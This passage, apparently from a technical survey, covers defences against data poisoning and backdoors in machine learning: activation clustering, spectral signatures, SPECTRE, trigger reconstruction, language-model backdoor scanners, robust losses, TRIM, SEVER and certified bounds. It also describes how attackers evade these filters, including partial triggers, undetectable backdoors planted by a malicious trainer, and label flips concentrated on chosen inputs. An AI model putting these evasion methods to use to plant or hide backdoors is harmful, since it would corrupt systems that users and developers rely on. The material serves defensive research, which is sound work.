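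On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. However, these tests poisoned between 10% and 33% of a class, and a two-way split is much worse at isolating a small group. If the clean activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, splitting them in half reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by about $0.64\,\sigma^2$. Isolating a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ at distance $\Delta$ reduces it by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. At 15% poison, isolating the poison gives the larger reduction once $\Delta$ exceeds about $2.2\sigma$. At 2.5%, $\Delta$ has to exceed about $5.1\sigma$, and at smaller distances the algorithm tends to split the clean data instead.

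### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same quantity, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, without forming clusters. Their method takes the following steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, and let $R(x_i)$ be its representation of example $i$ at a late layer.
2. For each class, subtract the class average $\bar R$ from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
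3. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)^\top v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects, and retrain from scratch.

The method works if the poison determines $v$. Let a class consist of clean examples with covariance $\Sigma_D$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned ones with covariance $\Sigma_W$, and let $\Delta$ now be the vector between their means. The covariance of the whole class is

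$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The last term adds variance along $\Delta$ only. If it is large enough, $v$ will point roughly along $\Delta$, and the poisoned examples will have the largest projections. Tran and colleagues proved that

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

is sufficient, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. A cut-off then exists that misclassifies less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group. With 5% poison, the means have to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

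In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. One round of filtering usually left fewer than ten of them and never more than 57. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. The same method was not useful when applied to the raw pixels.

The successes depended on a fairly large number of poisoned images with an obvious common trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which introduced a clean-label method that keeps the trigger out of the training images, tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of those was poisoned. Spectral signatures are still used on other kinds of data, such as program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor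 Detection* (2025) studies them on code, where every attack it tried reached a 100% success rate even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

### SPECTRE

The top singular vector can also miss the poison because clean data vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean representations have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 2.5% of the class is poison, shifted by 5 in the second direction. The poison adds $0.025 \times 0.975 \times 25 \approx 0.6$ to the variance in that direction, raising it to about 1.6. The filter will still use the first direction, where poisoned and clean examples look alike.

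Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, remove this difference by rescaling. They estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean examples with a robust method, one that a small share of poison cannot shift very far, and replace each representation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu).$$

The clean data now have variance 1 in every direction, so the poisoned direction in the example stands out with a variance of 1.6. An ordinary covariance estimate would include the poison and partly cancel this effect. Robust estimation in many dimensions takes a lot of data, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class for representations of 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to at most about a hundred dimensions. Its final score is a compromise between the length of $\tilde h$, which works badly when the poison stands out in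 only a few directions, and the projection of $\tilde h$ on the top direction, which works badly when the poison stands out in many.

With 125 images poisoned by a single altered pixel, the attack success rate was 63% without a defence. Filtering by spectral signatures raised it to 83%, because the filter removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. SPECTRE reduced it to zero. SPECTRE also held the success rate to at most 0.4% in every pixel and periodic-pattern attack that Hayase and colleagues tested. In the main tests against the clean-label backdoors of Turner and colleagues, it removed all the poisoned images, even when there were only 62.

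Other researchers have had less success with SPECTRE. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which plants backdoors in small synthetic training sets, found that the defence worked on some datasets, but that its detection accuracy on STL10, a set of photographs, was never above 50%.

### Removing the separation

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found a way for a data poisoner to get around activation clustering without controlling training. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had written that there was no obvious way to get around it. The attacker adds the trigger to a set of images but gives only some of them the chosen label, leaving the others with their correct labels.

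In the simplified classifier from the discussion of backdoors, each correctly labelled image with the trigger lowers the trigger's weight $v$. The network can no longer fit the data using the trigger alone, so it has to combine it with the rest of the picture, and the poisoned examples end up closer to the clean ones in its representations. The lower weight would also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger at test time. Using a different part of the trigger in different images also keeps the poisoned examples from forming a single cluster. Qi and colleagues report that the attacks got past filters that rely on poisoned and clean examples being separated in the representations, and kept a high success rate with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

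### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no filter can work on every dataset, because to a model a trigger is just another feature that helps to predict a label. They pasted pictures of hats onto ImageNet's cat photographs without changing the labels, and the trained model then tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat on. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat in a hat is hardly suspicious. Some triggers don't need an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can change the prediction of a model trained on unmodified ImageNet to "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that deer antlers do something similar on CIFAR-10.

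An attacker who adds a hundred photographs of cats in hats to a dataset produces the same dataset as a hundred cat owners who happen to upload those photographs. Any detection method that uses only the data must therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. To detect poisoning from the data alone, the developer has to assume something about what natural data look like or what attackers do.

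The argument is sound, but it covers only methods that rely on the data alone. A developer may also know who supplied each example, or be able to use a hash check to tell whether an image has changed since the dataset's release. The argument also doesn't establish how often the two worlds coincide in practice. A grey pixel in the same position in 500 mislabelled pictures is very unlikely to arise by chance, so a developer can reasonably assume that it is poison, though this assumption becomes less reliable if an attacker chooses a more natural trigger. A developer might also want to remove the tennis-ball shortcut, since anyone can exploit it. But many useful features are also rare, and a filter that removes them will reduce accuracy on unusual but genuine inputs.

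*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for natural triggers in models that nobody had poisoned, then applied activation clustering to images with and without the triggers it found. The scores overlapped, and many sets of purely clean images looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers. This supports Khaddaj and colleagues, because it suggests that the separation these filters look for comes from the usual way of planting a backdoor, and that a trigger can work without that separation.

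Having argued that some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of models on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have it, with higher values meaning a more confident prediction of the example's label. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

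the effect of one more such example. An attacker with $p$ poisoned examples needs $g$ to rise from a low value at $0$ to a high one at $p$, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. If another feature present in as many examples were stronger still, it would itself make a better backdoor, and the developer would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack and measured how each training image affected predictions on the others. The table shows percentage accuracy on images containing the trigger for four of the eight attacks they tried. An undamaged model would score about 87%. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier filter, assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones.

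| Attack and share of data poisoned | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 31 | 86 | 85 |
| Clean labels, 1.5% | 76 | 83 | 81 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Clean labels, 5% | 42 | 51 | 51 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Clean labels, simple version, 10% | 52 | 57 | 52 | 72 | 71 | 85 |

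The new filter gave consistent results, but inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on six of the eight attacks with a tiny fraction of the computation. SPECTRE performed poorly, which is hard to reconcile with its original results because Khaddaj and colleagues used its inventors' code. However, the network and the attacks were different, which suggests that a filter's success in one experiment is a weak guide to how it will perform in the next.

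Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption also failed once. With wrong labels on 5% of the data, half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the networks the backdoor completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% instead of 50% subsets solved the problem, but they diagnosed it by comparing the scores with the list of poisoned images, which a real developer would not have.

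### Reconstructing the trigger and pruning the network

Someone who downloads a trained model has no training data to filter. Li and colleagues note in their survey that defences for this situation typically need the model's parameters and a small set of clean examples.

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $t$, it searches for a pattern $r$ and a mask $m$ (which says how strongly to apply the pattern at each pixel) that turn any clean image into a member of that class:

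$$\min_{m,\,r}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot r),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1.$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term keeps the mask small. The pattern normally has to cover much of the image, but a small patch is enough if class $t$ has a backdoor. The method therefore flags any class whose mask is unusually small compared with the median, usually by more than about two robustly estimated standard deviations. If the mask sizes of a clean ten-class model were normally distributed, this cut-off would wrongly flag at least one class about 21% of the time. With hundreds of classes, a false alarm would be almost certain.

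The method assumes a small trigger. Hayase and colleagues note that defences of this kind fail against triggers that change a large part of the image, and Khaddaj and colleagues give their hat trigger as an example that evades them. Natural triggers such as antlers can also make an unpoisoned model look backdoored.

Fine-pruning, proposed by Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg in 2018, is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The developer runs clean examples through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, and then retrains briefly on clean data. This relies on the backdoor using neurons that are otherwise idle, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues object that fine-pruning lowers accuracy and needs trusted data, which may be expensive to collect.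 An attacker can also try to make the trigger use the same neurons as the ordinary task. Retraining on clean data is often not enough by itself, as Syros and colleagues showed with their backdoored coding agents.

No inspection can catch every backdoor if the attacker controlled the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet misclassifies any input after a slight change that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Proof that the trainer ran the correct algorithm doesn't rule this out, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the algorithm's random choices. Whoever publishes a checkpoint has this power, unlike an attacker who can only poison data.

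### Scanning language models

Reconstructing a trigger is much harder for text than for images. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ possible triggers of three tokens. The search also cannot move gradually from one token to another as it can with pixel values, and the scanner has no short list of classes to check.

BAIT, which Guangyu Shen and colleagues presented in 2025, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead. It tries each token as the start of a reply to ordinary prompts and measures how confidently the model continues. If fine-tuning has taught the model one fixed reply, the first token is often enough to make it produce the rest, whatever the prompt. The method is poorly suited to finding a backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure programs, because such a backdoor has no fixed reply.

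*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, presents a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise their fine-tuning data. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of that data, then tests them as possible triggers by looking for characteristic changes in the model's attention patterns and output probabilities. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal, but the model must have memorised enough of the poisoned data to reproduce it.

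Even an accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 public checkpoints has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 checkpoints, it would find 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and flag 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. A reconstructed trigger helps the developer check an alarm, because they can try it on the model and see how the model responds.

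## Robust estimators and robust loss functions

A developer can choose a training method that limits how much a few bad examples can change the result, instead of searching for the poisoned examples. Statisticians have worked on such methods since the 1960s, and the basic ideas are easiest to see in finding the centre of a list of numbers.

### One wild value

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. If someone changes the 5 to 5,000, the mean rises to 1,002 but the median stays at 3.

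An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate as far as they like. It is $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ numbers and about one half for their median, which stays within the range of the honest values as long as those are the majority.

Influence describes what a very small amount of contamination does. If $T(P)$ is the estimate for a distribution $P$, and $\delta_z$ is a distribution that always gives the value $z$, the influence of $z$ is

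$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\,\delta_z\big)-T(P)}{\epsilon}.$$

For the mean $\mu$ this is $z-\mu$, which has no limit. For the median $m$ it is $\pm 1/(2f(m))$, where $f$ is the density of the data, so a value of 5,000 has no more influence than a value of 5. That influence is still not zero, and in the federated example 20 attackers among 100 participants could shift the median by about a third of a standard deviation.

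### Huber loss

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. For a residual $r$, the gap between the true output and the prediction, the Huber loss with threshold $\delta$ is

$$\rho_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta,\\[2pt] \delta|r| - \tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |r|>\delta. \end{cases}$$

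The derivative of the Huber loss, $\psi_\delta(r)$, is the residual $r$ clipped to $[-\delta, \delta]$. Residuals within this range are treated as in least squares, and a larger residual has no more effect on the fit than one of size $\delta$.

Take the regression with eleven points at $(1,1)$ and one at $(10,-10)$. The best slope $w$ satisfies $\sum_i x_i\,\psi_\delta(y_i - w x_i) = 0$. With $\delta=1$, the cut-off reduces the poisoned point's residual to $-1$, and the equation becomes

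$$11\,(1-w) - 10 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \tfrac{1}{11}\approx 0.09.$$

That is better than the $-0.80$ of least squares, but still far from the clean slope of 1. The loss limits the residual, but the equation multiplies the limited residual by the input, which is 10. If the poisoned point had been at $(1,-10)$, with an extreme output but an ordinary input, the Huber slope would have been 0.91, compared with 0.08 for least squares.

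Moving the poisoned point further out makes the fit worse. The eleven good points have a combined pull of at most 11, so a poisoned point with an input above 11 can outweigh them. With the poisoned point at $(20,-20)$, the slope is $-0.97$. Huber loss therefore has a breakdown point of $1/n$ in regression, no better than least squares, unless something limits the inputs.

Huber loss failed in the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, even though all inputs stayed within the range of the real data. Their attack raised the mean squared error of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on house prices to 60 times its clean value. The error of Huber regression was 3.3 times higher still, even with the best of five thresholds. The poisoned points were too similar to real ones to produce the large residuals that the loss is designed to limit.

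### Trimming

Another option is to drop the worst-fitting points and refit. In the twelve-point example, the poisoned point has the largest residual by a small margin, so dropping it restores the slope to exactly 1.

Trimming only just worked here. Least squares balances the pulls, so the poisoned point's residual times its input equals, in size, the sum of the eleven good residuals. If the input is $x$, the poisoned residual is therefore $11/x$ times as large as a good one, which makes it smaller when $x$ is above 11. With the poisoned point at $(12,-12)$, trimming removes a good point, and the slope goes from $-0.86$ to $-0.87$. Repeating the step doesn't help, because the poisoned point still fits better than the good ones. Trimming can also fail against many similar poisoned examples, as the loss filter did, or when some genuine examples are unusual and hard to fit.

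Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, assumes $n$ clean and $p$ poisoned examples, with $p<n$, and looks for the $n$ examples that a single model can fit best:

$$\min_{\theta,\;|I|=n}\; \frac1n\sum_{i\in I}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Trying every subset would take far too long, so TRIM starts from a random subset of size $n$, fits a model to it, selects the $n$ examples with the smallest residuals, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

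They proved a bound for the exact solution, which for least squares takes only a few lines. Let $L^*$ be the average loss of a model trained on the clean data alone. The clean examples are one possible choice of $I$, so the smallest loss is at most $L^*$. Whatever subset wins must contain at least $n-p$ clean examples, and their squared errors add up to at most $nL^*$. The model's mean squared error on those examples is therefore at most

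$$\frac{n}{n-p}\,L^*.$$

With 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the bound is $1.25\,L^*$. Jagielski and colleagues treat this as roughly a limit on the overall error, arguing that any large subset of the clean data resembles the rest. But an attacker can influence which clean examples the procedure drops, and the bound does not cover those examples. If a fifth of the patients in a medical dataset belong to an unusual group, the model could be badly wrong about all of them without violating the bound. The procedure may also get stuck before it finds the exact solution, as trimming does with the point at $(12,-12)$.

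In every test with ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM's error was at most 1% above that of the clean model, and TRIM ran in about 0.02 seconds. The tests were not especially demanding, because the researchers gave TRIM the correct number of poisoned points and had optimised the attacks against models with no defence. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that TRIM depends heavily on a good estimate of the poisoning rate. Error rises if the estimate is too low, because poisoned points stay in the data, or too high, because TRIM removes useful examples.

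### Trimmed loss in deep networks

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, applied the same alternation to neural networks. A network that can memorise everything will eventually fit the bad examples too, but they found it usually fits the clean ones first. So they stopped the early rounds of training before the network had memorised much, kept the examples with the lowest loss, and retrained from scratch on those.

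Their theorem covers linear regression in which the adversary corrupts outputs but not inputs. If the clean share is large enough and the developer keeps fewer examples than there are clean ones, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, until only an error from ordinary noise remains. That error doesn't vanish as the dataset grows. The exact trimmed estimator has a breakdown point of one half in the linear setting, but it is hard to compute.

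The theorem does not apply to backdoors, because they alter inputs, so the evidence for the defence against them is experimental. Shen and Sanghavi replaced 5% of one CIFAR-10 class with mislabelled images that contained a trigger. Trimming 2% of the dataset reduced the attack success rate from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3% in the four cases they report. The defence worked poorly without early stopping. It would probably also work poorly against the clean-label backdoors of Turner and colleagues, who found that the network's loss on their poisoned images was low as long as the trigger was present.

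### SEVER

A point can have a small residual and still strongly influence the fit. At the least-squares fit in the twelve-point example, the gradient of half the squared error, $x(wx-y)$, is $-1.8$ for each good point and $+19.8$ for the poisoned one. The gradients sum to zero at the fit, so the gradient of a single poisoned point must cancel those of the other eleven wherever the point lies. A filter based on gradients will therefore also find the poisoned point at $(12,-12)$, where trimming by residual fails.

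*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) builds a general defence on this idea. The developer trains a model in the usual way and computes the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters. The developer then scores the examples as in spectral signatures, using these gradients instead of the network's representations, removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains and repeats. The method relies on the fact that a small group of examples can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point the same way.

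In high dimensions, filtering gradients along a single direction limits an attacker more than filtering them by length. Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. A typical one then lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the average, so a filter based on length has to accept poison at that distance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and all are shifted by $\sigma\sqrt d$ in the same direction, the average gradient moves by $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt d$. But, as with spectral signatures, a common shift of $\Delta$ also adds about $\varepsilon\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. To escape SEVER, the attacker has to keep this added variance from greatly exceeding $\sigma^2$, so $\Delta$ can be at most about $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which moves the average by about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. With 1% poison and the 5,116 dimensions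 of the Enron spam dataset, the attacker can move the average by about $0.7\sigma$ under the length filter and $0.1\sigma$ under SEVER.

The theorem has the same form. The adversary may inspect the clean data and replace any share $\varepsilon$ of them. If the variance of the remaining clean gradients is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their average is close to the true one, then with probability at least 9/10 SEVER returns parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss is no longer than

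$$\gamma + O\big(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how precisely the training algorithm finds a minimum. The dimension does not appear. For a convex loss, such as that of a linear model, a small gradient means that the loss is close to the best possible. For a deep network it means much less. It also offers no protection against backdoors, because a backdoored model can have an excellent average loss on clean inputs.

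Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on Enron against an attack that Koh and colleagues had designed to get past other filters, and reported the worst results from many settings of the attack. With 1% poison, the error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and 3% on clean data. With 3% poison, it rose to 13.5%. Some poisoned emails were classified correctly, and so had zero gradient, until SEVER removed the others. A third round of filtering reduced the error on the six most damaging attacks to at most 7.4%, but the researchers added that round only after seeing the failures. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% poison, the mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

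Those are good results for linear models, but the researchers gave SEVER an estimate of how much poison to expect. They also tuned the attack's settings rather than designing a new attack against SEVER.

### Losses for wrong labels

Researchers who study mislabelled data usually leave the dataset unchanged and change the loss. Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier gives to an example's label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, and its gradient is $-\tfrac1p\nabla p$. An example with $p=0.01$ therefore gets 100 times the weight of one with $p=1$. This speeds up learning from difficult examples but also gives mislabelled ones a large influence on training.

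Mean absolute error, which for a classifier equals $2-2p$, weights all examples equally. Summed over the $c$ possible labels, it always comes to the same constant, $C=2c-2$. Now suppose that each label has a chance $\eta$ of changing to one of the other $c-1$, chosen at random. If $R$ is the average loss with the right labels, the expected loss with the wrong ones mixed in is

$$(1-\eta)R + \frac{\eta}{c-1}(C-R) = \Big(1-\frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\Big)R + \frac{\eta\,C}{c-1}.$$

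If $\eta<(c-1)/c$, the factor in front of $R$ is positive, so the same model minimises both. With ten classes, this holds for any flip rate below 90%.

In practice this loss is hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network with it on clean photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes over the data, whereas cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They proposed a family of losses in between, generalised cross-entropy:

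$$\mathcal L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

The generalized cross-entropy loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the given label. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes $-\log p$, and at $q=1$ it is $1-p$, which is half the mean absolute error. Its gradient is $-p^{\,q-1}\nabla p$, so at the usual setting of $q=0.7$, an example with $p=0.01$ gets about 4 times the weight of one with $p=1$. A truncated version excludes examples whose $p$ falls below a threshold, so it is a form of trimming.

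### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the developer knows how often labels flip, they can cancel the effect on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for two classes. When both classes have the same flip rate $\eta<\tfrac12$, the corrected loss for an observed label $\tilde y$ is

$$\tilde\ell(\tilde y) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(\tilde y) - \eta\,\ell(-\tilde y)}{1-2\eta}.$$

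To check it, let the true label be $y$. The developer observes $y$ with probability $1-\eta$ and $-y$ with probability $\eta$. In the average of the two corrected losses, the $\ell(-y)$ terms cancel, and the rest is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)^2-\eta^2}{1-2\eta}\,\ell(y) = \ell(y).$$

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to many classes with a matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that label $i$ turns into label $j$. Their backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by $T^{-1}$. Their forward correction leaves the loss alone and applies the flips to the model's predictions before comparing them with the observed label $i$:

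$$-\log\sum_j T_{ji}\,\hat p_j,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the model's probability for class $j$. Forward correction usually worked better, perhaps because inverting $T$ causes numerical problems.

The success of forward correction depends heavily on knowing $T$. Patrini and colleagues relabelled 60% of the examples in each affected CIFAR-100 class as one similar class, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary training from 68.5% to 17.1%. Forward correction with the true $T$ restored accuracy to 68.4%, but with a $T$ estimated from the network's own predictions, accuracy was 15.9%. Estimates were much more useful on CIFAR-10, where a 32-layer network reached 53.6% without correction, 77.6% with an estimated $T$ and 87.6% with the true one.

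### Why chosen flips escape the proofs

All these proofs about labels assume that, within a class, every example is equally likely to have its label flipped. An attacker doesn't have to comply. Suppose a two-class dataset contains 90 copies of an input $u$ and 10 copies of an input $v$, and flips affect 10% of the labels. Write $\eta(x)$ for the flip rate at input $x$. With mean absolute error, the expected loss at that input is

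$$\big(1-2\eta(x)\big)\,\ell(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Random flips make the factor about 0.8 at both inputs, so the right answer still gives the lowest loss. If the attacker instead flips only the ten labels on $v$, the overall rate is still 10%, but the factor is 1 at $u$ and $-1$ at $v$, so the wrong answer now gives the lowest loss at $v$. Six flips would have been enough, because the factor turns negative once $\eta(v)$ exceeds one half.

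Generalised cross-entropy fails in the same way, as does the correction for a known noise rate. With $\eta=0.1$ and all ten labels on $v$ flipped, the corrected loss at $v$ is $1.125$ times the loss on the wrong label minus $0.125$ times the loss on the right one, which encourages even more confidence in the wrong answer.

This is the same problem as Kearns and Li's rare input, so no choice of loss can solve it when the labels are the only evidence about $v$. A model can still label $v$ correctly if $v$ is similar enough to $u$ that the model treats them alike. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also describes a method that estimates flip rates separately for different inputs, but the method needs some examples whose true labels it can infer, and the attacker has left none at $v$.

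Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments show how much the pattern of label flips matters, even without an attacker. In one set, they flipped labels at random across all ten CIFAR-10 classes. In another, they flipped 40% of the labels in each of five classes to one similar class, such as truck to car. This changes 20% of all labels, so a fair comparison is with random flips at a rate of 20%. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

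| Loss | Random flips, 20% of labels | Flips to similar classes, 20% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.0 | 80.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 83.7 | 45.5 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.8 | 76.7 |
| Truncated generalised cross-entropy | 89.7 | 82.3 |
| Forward correction, estimated rates | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Forward correction, true rates | 88.6 | 88.1 |

Generalised cross-entropy scored almost three points higher than ordinary cross-entropy on random flips, but more than three points lower on concentrated ones. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that when similar classes get mixed up, the network becomes confident about the wrong labels, so the loss doesn't give them less weight.

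Shen and Sanghavi made a similar comparison with 30% of the labels wrong, and the effect of the error pattern depended on the dataset. On a small subset of MNIST, ordinary training reached 91.2% accuracy with random flips but only 80.7% with systematic ones, where all the wrong labels in a class were the same. Trimming raised accuracy to 89.2% with systematic flips and made no difference with random ones. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached about 73.5% with either pattern, and trimming raised this to 88.2% with random flips and 87.1% with systematic ones.

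Even the concentrated flips in these experiments were random within each class. An attacker who picks individual images can do more damage, as Xiao and colleagues found with support vector machines. Neither Zhang and Sabuncu nor Patrini and colleagues tested their losses against such an attacker. Forward correction with the true rates held up best in the table, but only because the researchers gave it the exact rule they had used to flip the labels.

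## Certified bounds on the damage

The proofs for TRIM and SEVER concern a model's average loss. A certificate can instead cover a single prediction, such as the decision on one loan application, and some certificates also hold for deep networks.

### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. For a single prediction, let $f_D(x)$ be the answer that a fixed training procedure gives for input $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and let $|D \,\triangle\, D'|$ be the number of insertions and deletions that turn $D$ into $D'$. A certificate of size $k$ means that

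$$f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) \quad\text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \,\triangle\, D'| \le k.$$

The developer can use this guarantee without a clean dataset. If an attacker has already made up to $k$ changes to $D$, the clean dataset is one of the possible $D'$, so the model gives the same answer it would have given without the attack.

That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that two models agree, not that they are correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least $k$. An input without a certificate may still be safe, but the developer has no proof of it.

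Other certificates limit the average loss over all inputs. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this is often unacceptable for decisions about loans or parole. A guarantee that 95% of decisions are correct does not identify the people in the other 5%.

### A bound on the loss after filtering

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage an attacker can do once the sphere and slab filters have confined the poison to a region $\mathcal F$. The attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones, and training chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean examples is at most the total. The total at $\hat\theta$ is in turn no higher than at any other parameters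 $\theta$. So for every $\theta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell_i(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The right side does not depend on which points the attacker picked, and the developer can use whichever $\theta$ makes it smallest. Suppose some $\theta$ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and at most 0.2 on any point in $\mathcal F$. If the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the clean loss cannot exceed $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$. Under the hinge loss that support vector machines use, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is also at most 9%.

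To find a good $\theta$, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly look for the point in $\mathcal F$ that the current model fits worst and adjust the model to fit it better. The points found this way form an attack. When the loss is convex, this attack causes a training loss close to the bound, so the bound is not far above the worst training loss an attack could cause.

The guarantee holds only if the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data and the filter does not remove clean examples that matter. The loss function must also be convex, which rules out deep networks. In the main experiments, the filter used the true class centres, but a developer with poisoned data would have to estimate them.

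Under these conditions, with 30% poison, the bound on a support vector machine's error was 7% for telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 and 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks the researchers tried raised the error above 4%. Film reviews were far more vulnerable, as 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The review data have 89,527 dimensions, one for each distinct word, and many of the words have no bearing on whether a review is positive. This gives the attacker many ways to construct poisoned points that stay inside $\mathcal F$.

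The image results also got worse when the filter estimated the class centres from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, the filter still protected the digit classifier. With 30%, the attacker could move the estimated centres far enough to change the direction of the slab, and the error on digits reached 40%. Since the calculation requires clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for testing a filter on known datasets, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed model.

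### Deep Partition Aggregation

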